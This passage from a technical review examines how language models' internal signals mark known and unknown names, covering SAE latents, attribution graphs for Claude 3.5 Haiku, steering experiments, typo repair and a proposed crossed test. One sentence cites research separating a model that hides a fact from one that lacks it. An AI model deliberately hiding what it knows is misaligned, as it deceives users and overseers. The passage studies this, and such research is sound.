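Both heads pay more attention to the last token of a name when the model knows it. The latents could cause this difference directly. An attention head compares a query $q$ from the position doing the reading with a key from each earlier position, and the key is a matrix $W_K$ times the vector at that position. If we ignore the scaling that models apply first, adding a direction to the name's vector changes the comparison as follows:

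$$q \cdot W_K (x + \alpha d) = q \cdot W_K x + \alpha \, (q \cdot W_K d)$$

If $q \cdot W_K d$ is negative, the head attends less to the name and passes on less of whatever the name's vector contains.

Steering with the unknown direction reduced attention to the name even for known names, and steering with the known direction increased it for unknown ones. The steering strengths were 100 for the Gemma models and 20 for Llama, much lower than in the experiments on declining. The researchers compared each winning latent with ten random latents on 100 prompts and counted how many of the ten it beat by a statistically significant margin.

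| Model | Known latent increased attention more | Unknown latent reduced attention more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B, which beat only one random latent, while the second-best beat nine. So the latent that best separates unknown names in that model isn't the one that reduces attention to them, and a good detector need not be part of the mechanism it reveals.

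If the unknown latent is active on a misspelled famous name, this mechanism could make the model get a stored fact wrong. The heads would attend less to "Michael Joordan" and might fail to extract "basketball", even if the early layers had already retrieved it. The error would look like a knowledge gap, except that correcting the spelling would fix it.

The directions also affect how the model answers direct questions about its knowledge. The researchers asked, "Are you sure you know the player…? Answer yes or no." Without steering, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown direction to known names weakened that preference, and adding the known direction to unknown names strengthened it slightly. The latents therefore identified unknown names better than the model's own answers to this question did.

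### A separate latent that predicts errors

Besides the latents for names, Ferrando and colleagues looked for one that is more active when a chat model is about to answer wrongly, whether or not the model knows the name. They excluded the questions it declined to answer and compared its correct answers with its errors.

For this they used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers, because Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They read the activations at layer 13 just before the model writes its answer, when it has processed the whole question, including which attribute it asks for. They left out players because the model declined to answer nearly all questions about them.

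Here they scored latents by how strongly they were active, using the t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}}{n_{\text{correct}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{n_{\text{error}}}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the latent's average activation on correct answers and on errors. The denominator estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. As before, the researchers chose the latent whose lowest score across types was highest.

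A large t-statistic is evidence that the averages differ, but it doesn't make a latent a good detector. Suppose a latent averages 0.8 before correct answers and 2.0 before errors, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and 200 answers in each group. The t-statistic is 8 (ignoring the sign), which is very strong evidence of a difference. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC is still only about 0.71. With 2,000 answers in each group, the t-statistic would rise to about 25 and the AUROC would stay the same.

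The latent reached an AUROC of 0.732 on test questions, which is useful but would miss many errors. On ordinary text, it is most active on statements about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It may therefore represent the general idea that something is unknown, which the chat model also uses when its own answer is uncertain.

This result comes closer to measuring missing facts than the separation scores do, because the labels apply to individual answers. But the errors include questions about both unknown and known names, and Ferrando and colleagues plot the two kinds separately but give only a combined AUROC. If the latent does much better on unknown names, part of the 0.732 reflects unfamiliar names, and the AUROC for errors about known names would be lower.

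### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar wording?

Ferrando and colleagues interpret the name latents as a form of self-knowledge, in which the latents represent whether the model can recall facts about an entity. The published paper says the results suggest this, while the abstract on the conference website uses the stronger word "shows". The latents might instead represent whether the wording of a name matches something in the model's training data. Familiar wording and recallable facts usually occur together, because a model can recall few facts about a name that rarely appeared in its training data. The paper's examples of the unknown latent show where the two interpretations might differ.

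| Unknown latent active | Familiar counterpart | Does the model lack the facts? | Is the wording unfamiliar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wilson Brown" | LeBron James | Yes | Only as a combination |
| "Anthon" (a city) | San Francisco | Probably | Yes |
| "20 Angry Men" | *12 Angry Men* | Yes, if there is no such film | One number differs |
| "Turquoise Submarine" | "Yellow Submarine" | Yes, there is no such Beatles song | One word differs |
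| "Michael Joordan" | Michael Jordan | Probably not | One letter differs |

Misspelling alone can't explain these examples, since "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" consist of common, correctly spelled words. To fit all five rows, the wording explanation has to be that the latent is active when the combination of words in the whole name is new. The knowledge explanation fits the first four rows, but it fits "Michael Joordan" only if the typo stops the model from retrieving facts about Jordan.

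The latent is active on "Turquoise Submarine" even though the title would remind most readers of "Yellow Submarine", so a close resemblance to a famous title isn't enough to keep it inactive. This activation is correct, because facts about "Yellow Submarine" aren't facts about a song called "Turquoise Submarine", and a model that supplied them would be making an error.

Most of the experiments don't help to choose between the two readings. The steering and attention experiments show what the directions do once they are active, but not what normally activates them. A chat model that has learned to decline questions about unfamiliar names would behave the same way under both readings. The new songs don't help either, because both their titles and the facts about them are mostly new to the model.

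The labels give some support to the interpretation that the latents track knowledge, because they depend on what the model answers and not on how a name is written. The requirement that a latent work on all four types also supports it, because an accidental feature of one type is then unlikely to explain the result. But the model has rarely seen the names of rarely mentioned players, films, cities and songs, so unfamiliar wording could still produce high scores on every type.

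The end of a famous name is easy to predict, so Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents only track how predictable a token is from the text before it. They measured the correlation between each latent's activation and the probability that the model had given to the token, across a large sample of web text. The correlations were all below 0.07, and they concluded that predictability can't explain the latents.

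For the known latent, that conclusion is too strong. A latent that is active on very few tokens can't have a high correlation with anything that varies across all of them. If we treat it as on or off and active on a share $p$ of the tokens, and those tokens are $k$ standard deviations more predictable than the others, the correlation is about

$$r = k\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The known latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so its correlation with token predictability would be just 0.077 even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the others. The measured correlation was 0.067, which corresponds to a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, so predictability may matter quite a lot for this latent.

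The result for the unknown latents is more convincing. If they tracked surprising tokens, their correlations should be negative, but the values were zero in Gemma 2 2B, 0.009 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.047 in Llama. The researchers do mention that the tokens on which these latents are active tend to have somewhat lower probabilities. The result is also evidence only against an effect of single surprising tokens. A made-up name such as "Zephyrion" may split into several tokens, and the last one can be easy to predict from the others even though the whole name is new. Testing the wording explanation would require measuring how unusual the whole name is, using names rather than general web text.

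*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives another reason to separate recognition from knowledge. In the models it covers, a familiarity signal is present even at small sizes, while factual knowledge appears only in larger ones. The signal also gives similar scores to obscure real entities and invented ones. Unlike the Gemma latents, this signal is based on how activations spread out, so the two may behave differently. But if the Gemma latents also work by recognising names, they would mark a missing fact only when the name is unfamiliar.

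The researchers' own example, the misspelled name Michael Joordan, could partly test whether the unknown latent tracks missing knowledge. One could ask Gemma which sport Michael Joordan played and record the latent. If Gemma answers "basketball" while the latent is active, the latent is responding to the misspelling, not to missing knowledge. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the mechanism that reduces attention to the name could have caused it. If steering against the unknown direction then produced "basketball", the model had the fact all along. Asking the same question about an invented player would show whether "basketball" was only a guess. Testing names in general would require many such pairs, along with known and unknown names matched for spelling and length.

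## How the familiarity signal affects answering and declining

Ferrando and colleagues showed that a direction for unknown names can make Gemma 2 decline a question, but they did not explain many of the steps between reading the name and declining. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. In a chat, Haiku appears to decline by default, and a familiar name switches the default off.

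### How to trace a circuit

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs with 30 million simpler units, which they call features. Features are much like SAE latents, but an SAE only rewrites the activations at one point in the model, while the transcoder reproduces what the MLPs compute. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each feature raises or lowers later ones.

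For a given prompt and next word, these contributions form an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues kept the graph's most influential parts and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "can't answer". The graph describes the imitation, so they turned groups of features up or down in Haiku itself to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. It also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given. In Gemma 2, the name latents changed how much the model attended to a name. If the same happens in Haiku, the graph would not show it.

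### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

When Haiku continues plain text with no chat formatting, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Text that starts this way nearly always continues with a sport, so naming one is a reasonable prediction, even though nothing about the name suggests pickleball. In a chat, Haiku instead produces an apology and a statement that it can't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

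In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards the apology. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it has too little information.

Features that are active on all kinds of chat prompts directly activate the features that lead Haiku to decline, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe declining as the default. "Unknown name" features activate them further. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names both activate the "unknown name" features, so Haiku seems to treat any name as unfamiliar unless other features intervene.

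The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. Haiku answers "Basketball". Both the Jordan features and a general pathway that favours naming a sport whenever the question contains the word "sport" support that answer.

A toy version with invented numbers makes the logic easier to check. Let $k$ be the strength of the "known" features, $u$ that of the "unknown name" features and $c$ that of the "can't answer" features:

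$$u = \max(0,\ 1 - k) \qquad c = \max(0,\ 1 + u - 2k)$$

The 1 in the second formula is the default from the chat format. Suppose the model declines when $c$ is above 1. For Batkin, $k$ is 0, so $u$ is 1 and $c$ is 2, and the model declines. If $k$ is 1.5 for Jordan, $u$ and $c$ are both 0, and the model answers.

### Turning the features up and down

When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, reports that the model quite consistently chose chess. When the researchers turned down the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

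Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Haiku decline, which the researchers hadn't expected. This needn't contradict the proposed circuit, because the "known" features also suppress "can't answer" directly. In the toy version, forcing $u$ up to 1 while $k$ stays at 1.5 still leaves $c$ at 0. The failed intervention may show only that this suppression is strong.

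More seriously, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activations to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments are good evidence that these features can make Haiku answer or decline, but weaker evidence about how much they contribute in an ordinary chat.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an error that Haiku made without any intervention from them. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not help write.

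The researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one of his papers. The graph looked much like the one for Batkin, with "can't answer" features active, two features for unknown names feeding them, and no "known answer" features active. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features up, Haiku made up a paper for Batson too.

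Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features that were active on the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly. They suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. As the researchers turned down the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the suppressed features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

In the toy version, Karpathy might have a $k$ of 0.8. That makes $u$ 0.2, and $c$ is 0 because 1 + 0.2 − 1.6 is negative, so the model answers. Lowering $k$ to 0.2 raises $u$ to 0.8 and $c$ to 1.4, and the model declines. Neither formula depends on the question, so with $k$ at 0.8 the model would answer whether someone asked for Karpathy's profession or the title of his third paper.

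The real circuit may be less crude than this, because the "known answer" features aren't limited to familiar names. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Haiku determines whether it has an answer. They write that it is unclear whether the circuit "reflects a deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge", or whether Haiku is "simply making a plausible guess of what it is likely to know about". The Karpathy error supports the second reading. Such a guess would often be right, since most questions about famous people are about what made them famous, but it would fail on obscure questions about them.

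In the Karpathy example, Haiku evidently had information about his field, which is how it came up with such a plausible paper. This doesn't quite fit Anthropic's plain-language account, which describes this kind of error as one where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

Haiku's error about Karpathy came from a single wording of the question, so it is also unclear whether Haiku knew any of his papers. Haiku may likewise have stored one of Batson's titles and declined anyway. If Haiku could name Karpathy as the author when given the title of one of his papers, the "known answer" features would have correctly indicated that it had the knowledge, and the error would be a failure of recall.

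### Declining in character

In a later experiment, Haiku said "I don't know" to a question it could answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025), a collection of early results, reports that when a researcher told Haiku it was a preschool student and then asked for the square root of 27, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks instead. Without that instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

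The attribution graph linked the word "preschool" to features for young children, then to features for a child speaking and for the assistant playing a role, and from there to "I don't know". Tripling the strength of just the first of these role-play features made Haiku answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age.

A feature for problems that aren't easy to solve also contributed. It was active on the square root of 27 even in the graduate-student version, so it couldn't make Haiku decline by itself. It was inactive on the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered. Turning it up on that question made the preschooler more likely to decline.

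So the "I don't know" features can become active while the model has the answer. Haiku may well have been portraying a child sensibly, with the features correctly representing what the child wouldn't know. If so, the features track what the current character could answer, and the ordinary assistant is one more character. In such cases, a detector that reads these features would wrongly report that the model lacks the fact.

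Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, and this one comes from a single prompt. The question also contained no name, so the result concerns the last steps of the circuit, where several influences combine, and not how the model recognizes names.

*Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) uses questions about named entities to separate whether a model knows a fact from whether its behaviour expresses that knowledge. It keeps the knowledge fixed while changing the behaviour. A model that hides a fact and a model that lacks it can give the same wrong answer, so researchers can't label the activations from the answer alone.

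### Models that answer by default

Haiku declines by default, but not all models do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small chat models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, including some about events after the models' training cutoff. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly, much as a model that declines by default would. Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third of the post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly and made up answers to the rest.

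All 147 questions that Qwen declined were about events after the cutoff. It never declined an obscure question about an earlier event, although it got two thirds of those wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, so Qwen may have responded to the date more than to any sign of a missing fact. Kazei also searched the 32,768 latents of a Qwen SAE for one that marks made-up answers, and found none that clearly did. He concludes that Qwen answers by default, and suggests that chat training sets a model's default. A familiarity signal can therefore exist without producing refusals, as in the Bielik models, which almost never decline.

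Kazei then looked for the direction in Qwen's activations that best separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and shifted the activations along it. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind. Strengths are relative to the average length of the activation vector.

| Without a push, Qwen… | Pushed towards declining (0.9×) | Pushed away from declining (1.2×) |
| --- | --- | --- |
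| Answered wrongly | 30% declined | 10% declined |
| Declined | 100% declined | 17% declined, 77% wrong |
| Answered correctly | 57% correct | 93% correct |

The push towards declining changed the first word much more reliably than the whole response. It gave 97% of the questions that Qwen had answered wrongly an opening typical of its refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but most of the responses then gave an answer anyway. Kazei got about the same share of full refusals by writing the opening words himself, without changing the activations.

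That match occurs because he changed the vector after Qwen's last layer and at the last token of the prompt, where the change can affect only the next word. A change in an earlier layer could have a larger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, he changed the vector at layer 19 of 26 and turned 30% to 40% of the wrong answers into refusals at moderate strengths, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. At an extreme strength, he turned 87% into refusals.

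Qwen still gave most of its correct answers when pushed towards declining. Even when the push forced a hedged opening, the model often gave the right fact a few words later. Counting refusals by their first words would have recorded these as questions the model couldn't answer. The opposite push turned refusals mostly into wrong answers. This is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge, because those questions all concerned events after the cutoff and Qwen probably had few of the facts.

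### A large effect in the wrong direction

If a model's familiarity signal affects whether it declines, adjusting the signal might improve calibration, which here means declining when the model lacks the answer and answering when it has it. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B.

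The first step was to repeat Ferrando and colleagues' search for latents. The best latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown names across entity types.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SAE latent | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |
| Difference between the two group averages | 0.859 | Not given |

Vicentino calls the latent and the probe statistically indistinguishable, and concludes that the latent classifies no better but has the advantage that people can interpret it. The intervals are wide, though, so the probe could still be clearly better. Comparing the two detectors on the same pairs of names would be more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals. Either way, someone who only wants a detector has no reason here to train an SAE first.

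Steering the single latent had no effect on calibration. Vicentino then switched off 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the SAE's total, and compared the result with switching off random sets of 200. One can express such a comparison as

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{selected}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a change in the model's behaviour and sd is the standard deviation across the random sets. The selected latents scored between 4 and 8, far more than chance would explain. In earlier work with much larger sets, random latents had done about as much as selected ones, so this looked like progress.

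Vicentino then had Claude judge whether the answers were correct. The table shows the results for known entities, with the last row worked out from the other two.

| Response | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Neither, presumably declined | 30% | 23% |

On known entities, the model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 23%, but its share of wrong answers rose by 15 points. About half of that rise corresponds to fewer correct answers and half to fewer refusals. Counting only refusals could make the change look like an improvement, because a calibrated model should decline less often when it knows the entity.

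The value of $z$ measures the size of a change, not whether the change helps. Two interventions that each turn seven refusals in a hundred into answers will have the same $z$ on a count of refusals, even if all seven answers are right in one case and wrong in the other. The random control rules out the explanation that switching off any 200 latents would have the same effect, but the effect of switching off these particular latents could still be harmful.

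Some random controls are also stricter than others. If the random latents come from the whole SAE, most of them will be inactive on any given prompt, and switching off an inactive latent does nothing. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used a stricter control on multiple-choice questions, drawing its random latents from those that were active. It steered each latent at three strengths and checked whether the effect on the answers grew at every step. This happened in 51.8% of cases with latents that an audit had selected as predictors of errors, only slightly more often than with random latents (46.6%).

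The model's starting accuracy was only 8%, even though the entities were supposed to be known. Perhaps the questions were hard or the judge was strict, but the model couldn't supply most of the facts it was asked for. "Known" in this test seems to mean that the model recognises the name, and a latent that is good at detecting recognised names can't be expected to distinguish the few questions the model can answer from the rest.

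Other results are more encouraging. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder extracted directions linked to made-up facts about unknown entities, and used them to change a model's behaviour while disrupting little else. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* trains the effect of steering into the weights, so that models answer questions about facts they have learned and abstain from others. This doesn't contradict Vicentino's result, because training can change which questions a model declines, whereas switching off a fixed set of latents removes whatever information they carried on every question.

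### What a causal test can establish

A chat model could learn to decline whenever a name splits into more than three tokens. A researcher who found the model's direction for long names could add it to make the model decline questions about Michael Jordan, or remove it to make the model answer questions about invented people with long names. Random directions of the same size would have neither effect. The long-name direction would pass these causal tests because the model uses it to decide when to decline, but it would be a poor guide to what the model knows.

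Familiarity is a much better guide to a model's knowledge than token count, but the same limit applies to both. Steering and ablation can show that a model uses a signal, but not that the signal matches what the model knows. Testing that requires labels for whether the model knows each individual fact, assigned independently of whether it declined.

Researchers can use these labels to check whether an intervention improves calibration. Take 100 questions that the model can answer under some wording and 100 that it can't answer under any. Suppose two interventions each produce 40 extra refusals, so counting refusals wouldn't distinguish them. The first adds all 40 among the questions the model can't answer, replacing 40 likely errors with refusals. The second adds 20 in each group, so it prevents 20 likely errors but also blocks 20 answers the model could have given.

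## Separating odd spelling from unknown names

Gemma 2's latent for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", and typos raise both the number of active latents and the energy score. A detector may therefore flag a name as unknown only because it is misspelled. This is a false alarm only if the model's early layers can turn "Joordan" back into "Jordan".

### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers split most rare words, and many names, into several tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B treats the tokens of a split word as one unit. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual position (so "ing" stayed at the end). A simple classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword based on the four examples with the most similar activations at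 the last token.

In the first few layers, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. By layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. One token before the end of the word, it reached only 61%, so most of the difference between words and nonwords appears once the word is complete. The classifier labeled some rare real words as gibberish, such as "Unitarianism", and labeled "nonwith" as a real word. The model seems to represent rare words much as it represents nonwords. Obscure people cause the same problem for detectors of unknown names.

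The model can usually recover a word that has been split into unusual pieces. Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the entry in the embedding table closest to the vector at the last piece. At layer 15 this entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer.

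Words without their own token have no table entry to compare with, so the researchers inserted the vector from each word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced 64% of the words. It could not reproduce 22.6% of them with a vector from any layer.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the joining as two steps. Attention in the first layers copies information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLPs then add a vector for the whole word. To test the second step, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and switched off the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. Only about 5% of the layers had such outputs, but switching them off lowered the recovery rate from 85% to 18%. Switching off the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

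They also tested what this does to facts by asking for the capitals of countries.

| Country name | MLP outputs switched off | Correct capitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One token | None | 95% |
| Split in two | None | 88% |
| Split in two | Random | 74% |
| Split in two | Those matching the country's name | 41% |

The random outputs lower accuracy by 14 points, so part of the drop has nothing to do with the name. The further 33-point drop is good evidence that a model can lose access to a fact because it failed to assemble the name. The fact is still stored, since the same model gets 95% of the capitals right when the country is a single token.

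Other models join words in a similar way. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found a two-stage mechanism in twelve models from eight families, and *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models rebuild words even from single characters. But *Inside the LLM Word Factory* compared each split word with its own single-token form, which most full names don't have, so it doesn't show whether the same mechanism handles words and names that always take several tokens.

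In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a position, and those just before it, from the vector at that position. At the last token of a known name, this information fades quickly in the early layers. At the position of "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" become hard to recover. Feucht and colleagues interpret the fading as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole.

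They turned this into an erasure score. At every position in a sequence of $n$ tokens, probes try to recover the two tokens before it, and at the last position also the token itself. The researchers measure how far the probability of each correct token drops between layers 1 and 9. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{self}} + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n + 1}$$

where $D_{\text{self}}$ is the drop for the last token itself, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the total drop for earlier tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the total for tokens outside it. Take "Calgary", which consists of "Cal", "g" and "ary", with some invented values. The last token's own probability drops by 0.6, the three drops inside the word are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and the three outside are 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The score is (0.6 + 1.8 − 0.2) / 7, or about 0.31.

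A model might not erase the individual tokens of a name it has never seen. The name would then get a low erasure score, so the score could be used to detect familiar names, but it would need to improve a lot first. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out units in 500 Wikipedia articles, it found under 2% of the multi-token words for Llama 2. They also tested only known entities, and mention invented towns and people who aren't famous as an open question.

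### Repairing a typo

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their first recovery test on words with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or adding one. In the best layer, about 40% of the misspelled words were closest to the correct word, and 66% were closest to it in at least one layer. Both figures are well below those for correctly spelled words that were only split, so changing the letters seems to hinder recovery more than splitting the word does.

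The model may still be able to use the remaining third of the misspelled words. The test counts a word as recovered only if its vector is closest to the original embedding, but *Inside the LLM Word Factory* points out that a different vector could support the same later processing.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that repair typos. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept the definitions it got right and inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, as in "a youneg swan".

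"Youneg" takes two tokens and "young" takes one, so a neuron could respond to the extra token instead of the typo. To control for this, Tsuji and colleagues made a third version in which the correctly spelled "young" was also two tokens, "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron as

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\ s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where each $s$ is the neuron's average activation on one version. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.85 on split words. Compared with clean text alone, it looks like a typo neuron with a difference of 0.7. The score is only 0.05, because the neuron mostly responds to the split.

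The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and switched them off in three Gemma 2 models. The table shows the share of words the models then named correctly.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definitions | One typo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 86% |
| | Random | 98% | 87% |
| | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100% | 93% |
| | Random | 99% | 96% |
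| | Typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100% | 95% |
| | Random | 98% | 94% |
| | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But in all three models, switching them off lowered scores on clean definitions at least as many points as on misspelled ones, which is not what we would expect if their main function were to repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process grammar and word structure in general, and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts. The evidence for special attention heads is weaker still, because switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the "typo heads" in both larger models.

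In every model examined, many of the typo neurons were in the middle layers, which also contain the best latents for known and unknown names. A detector that reads those layers may therefore be using activations from before the model has finished processing a misspelled name's spelling.

The split words are a sensible control, but they may not be neutral. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models correctly spelled text divided into unusual tokens. Chat models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance across 20 benchmarks with random splits, and 90.8% with one character per token, but they treated the text as if it contained misspellings. A neuron that represents "this word looks misspelled" could therefore be active on "y" and "oung" too, in which case the subtraction would remove the kind of neuron Tsuji and colleagues were looking for.

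### Different names for the same thing

Recognising a person takes more than recovering each word of the name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, group mentions by what they refer to. The data include names shared by several things, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, and things with several names, such as the New Zealand rugby team known as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

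For each entity, they compared the vectors close to its average with the vectors that really belonged to it. Purity is the share of the nearby vectors that belong to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's vectors that are nearby. They combined the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{purity} \times \text{inverse purity}}{\text{purity} + \text{inverse purity}}$$

If 8 of 10 nearby vectors are mentions of Joe Biden, but he has 16 mentions in total, then purity is 0.8, inverse purity is 0.5 and $F_1$ is about 0.62.

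Across all levels of difficulty, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 when one name could refer to several things, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one thing had several names. Sakata and colleagues call these figures AUCs, but they summarise $F_1$ and aren't comparable with a detector's AUROC. In Llama 2 7B, the score for things with several names rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. This fits the evidence that early layers assemble names.

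The study measured the distance between two names as the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan" are 1/15, or about 0.07, apart. The models' scores dropped noticeably only above 0.8, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. This result may not hold for typos, even though they change a name much less. The alternative names in the data are ones that people use, so the model has probably read many of them, while it may never have seen a particular typo.

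The grouping also seems to affect answers. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where their headquarters were, using different names for each one. Answers agreed 71% of the time for 20 organisations with similar names, and 39% for 20 with very different names. The second group may also be harder to answer questions about for other reasons, though, such as a merger or a move.

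Other work suggests that small spelling changes are often harmless. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for the same facts using different names for the same subject. Their answers were most consistent across spelling variants, such as changes in capitals, punctuation or accents, and much less consistent across abbreviations and alternative names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the public figures they resembled.

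*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives a possible explanation. It identified early-layer neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, each tied to one entity, and many still worked when the name had a typo, was an acronym or was in another language. Switching them off made the model forget the corresponding entity in 131 of 200 cases. The results were much less consistent in other model families, so other models may not connect "Joordan" to Jordan in this way.

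### The crossed test

A test must vary familiarity and spelling separately to show what a detector responds to. The smallest such test has four groups of names.

| | Normal spelling | Odd spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| Unknown | Wilson Brown | Wilson Broown |

All four groups should use the same question template, and the misspelled known and unknown names should have the same kinds of typo. The groups also need the same distribution of token counts. Tokenizers tend to give common names few tokens, and a typo usually adds one, so the safest approach is to start with a large pool of names and typos and keep those whose token counts match. Artificially splitting correctly spelled names into more tokens would also equalise the counts, but the model may then treat those names as misspelled.

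Suppose a researcher tests three detectors on 100 names in each group. The table gives invented firing rates.

| Group | Form detector | Familiarity detector | Exact-match detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known, normal | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Known, odd | 80% | 12% | 80% |
| Unknown, normal | 8% | 85% | 85% |
| Unknown, odd | 82% | 88% | 90% |

The form detector fires only on odd spelling, and the familiarity detector only on unknown people. The exact-match detector fires on any name that the model hasn't seen in exactly that form. Under the wording explanation, Ferrando and colleagues' latents are exact-match detectors.

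A careless test would compare normally spelled famous names with oddly spelled invented ones. The detectors look almost equally good on those two groups, with AUROCs of 0.885, 0.915 and 0.925, and the exact-match detector looks best.

Comparing all four groups gives the average effect of each factor. Odd spelling raises the form detector's firing rate by 75 points in known names and 74 in unknown ones, an average of 74.5. Being unknown raises it by only 2.5 points on average. For the familiarity detector, the average effects are 5 points for odd spelling and 78 for being unknown.

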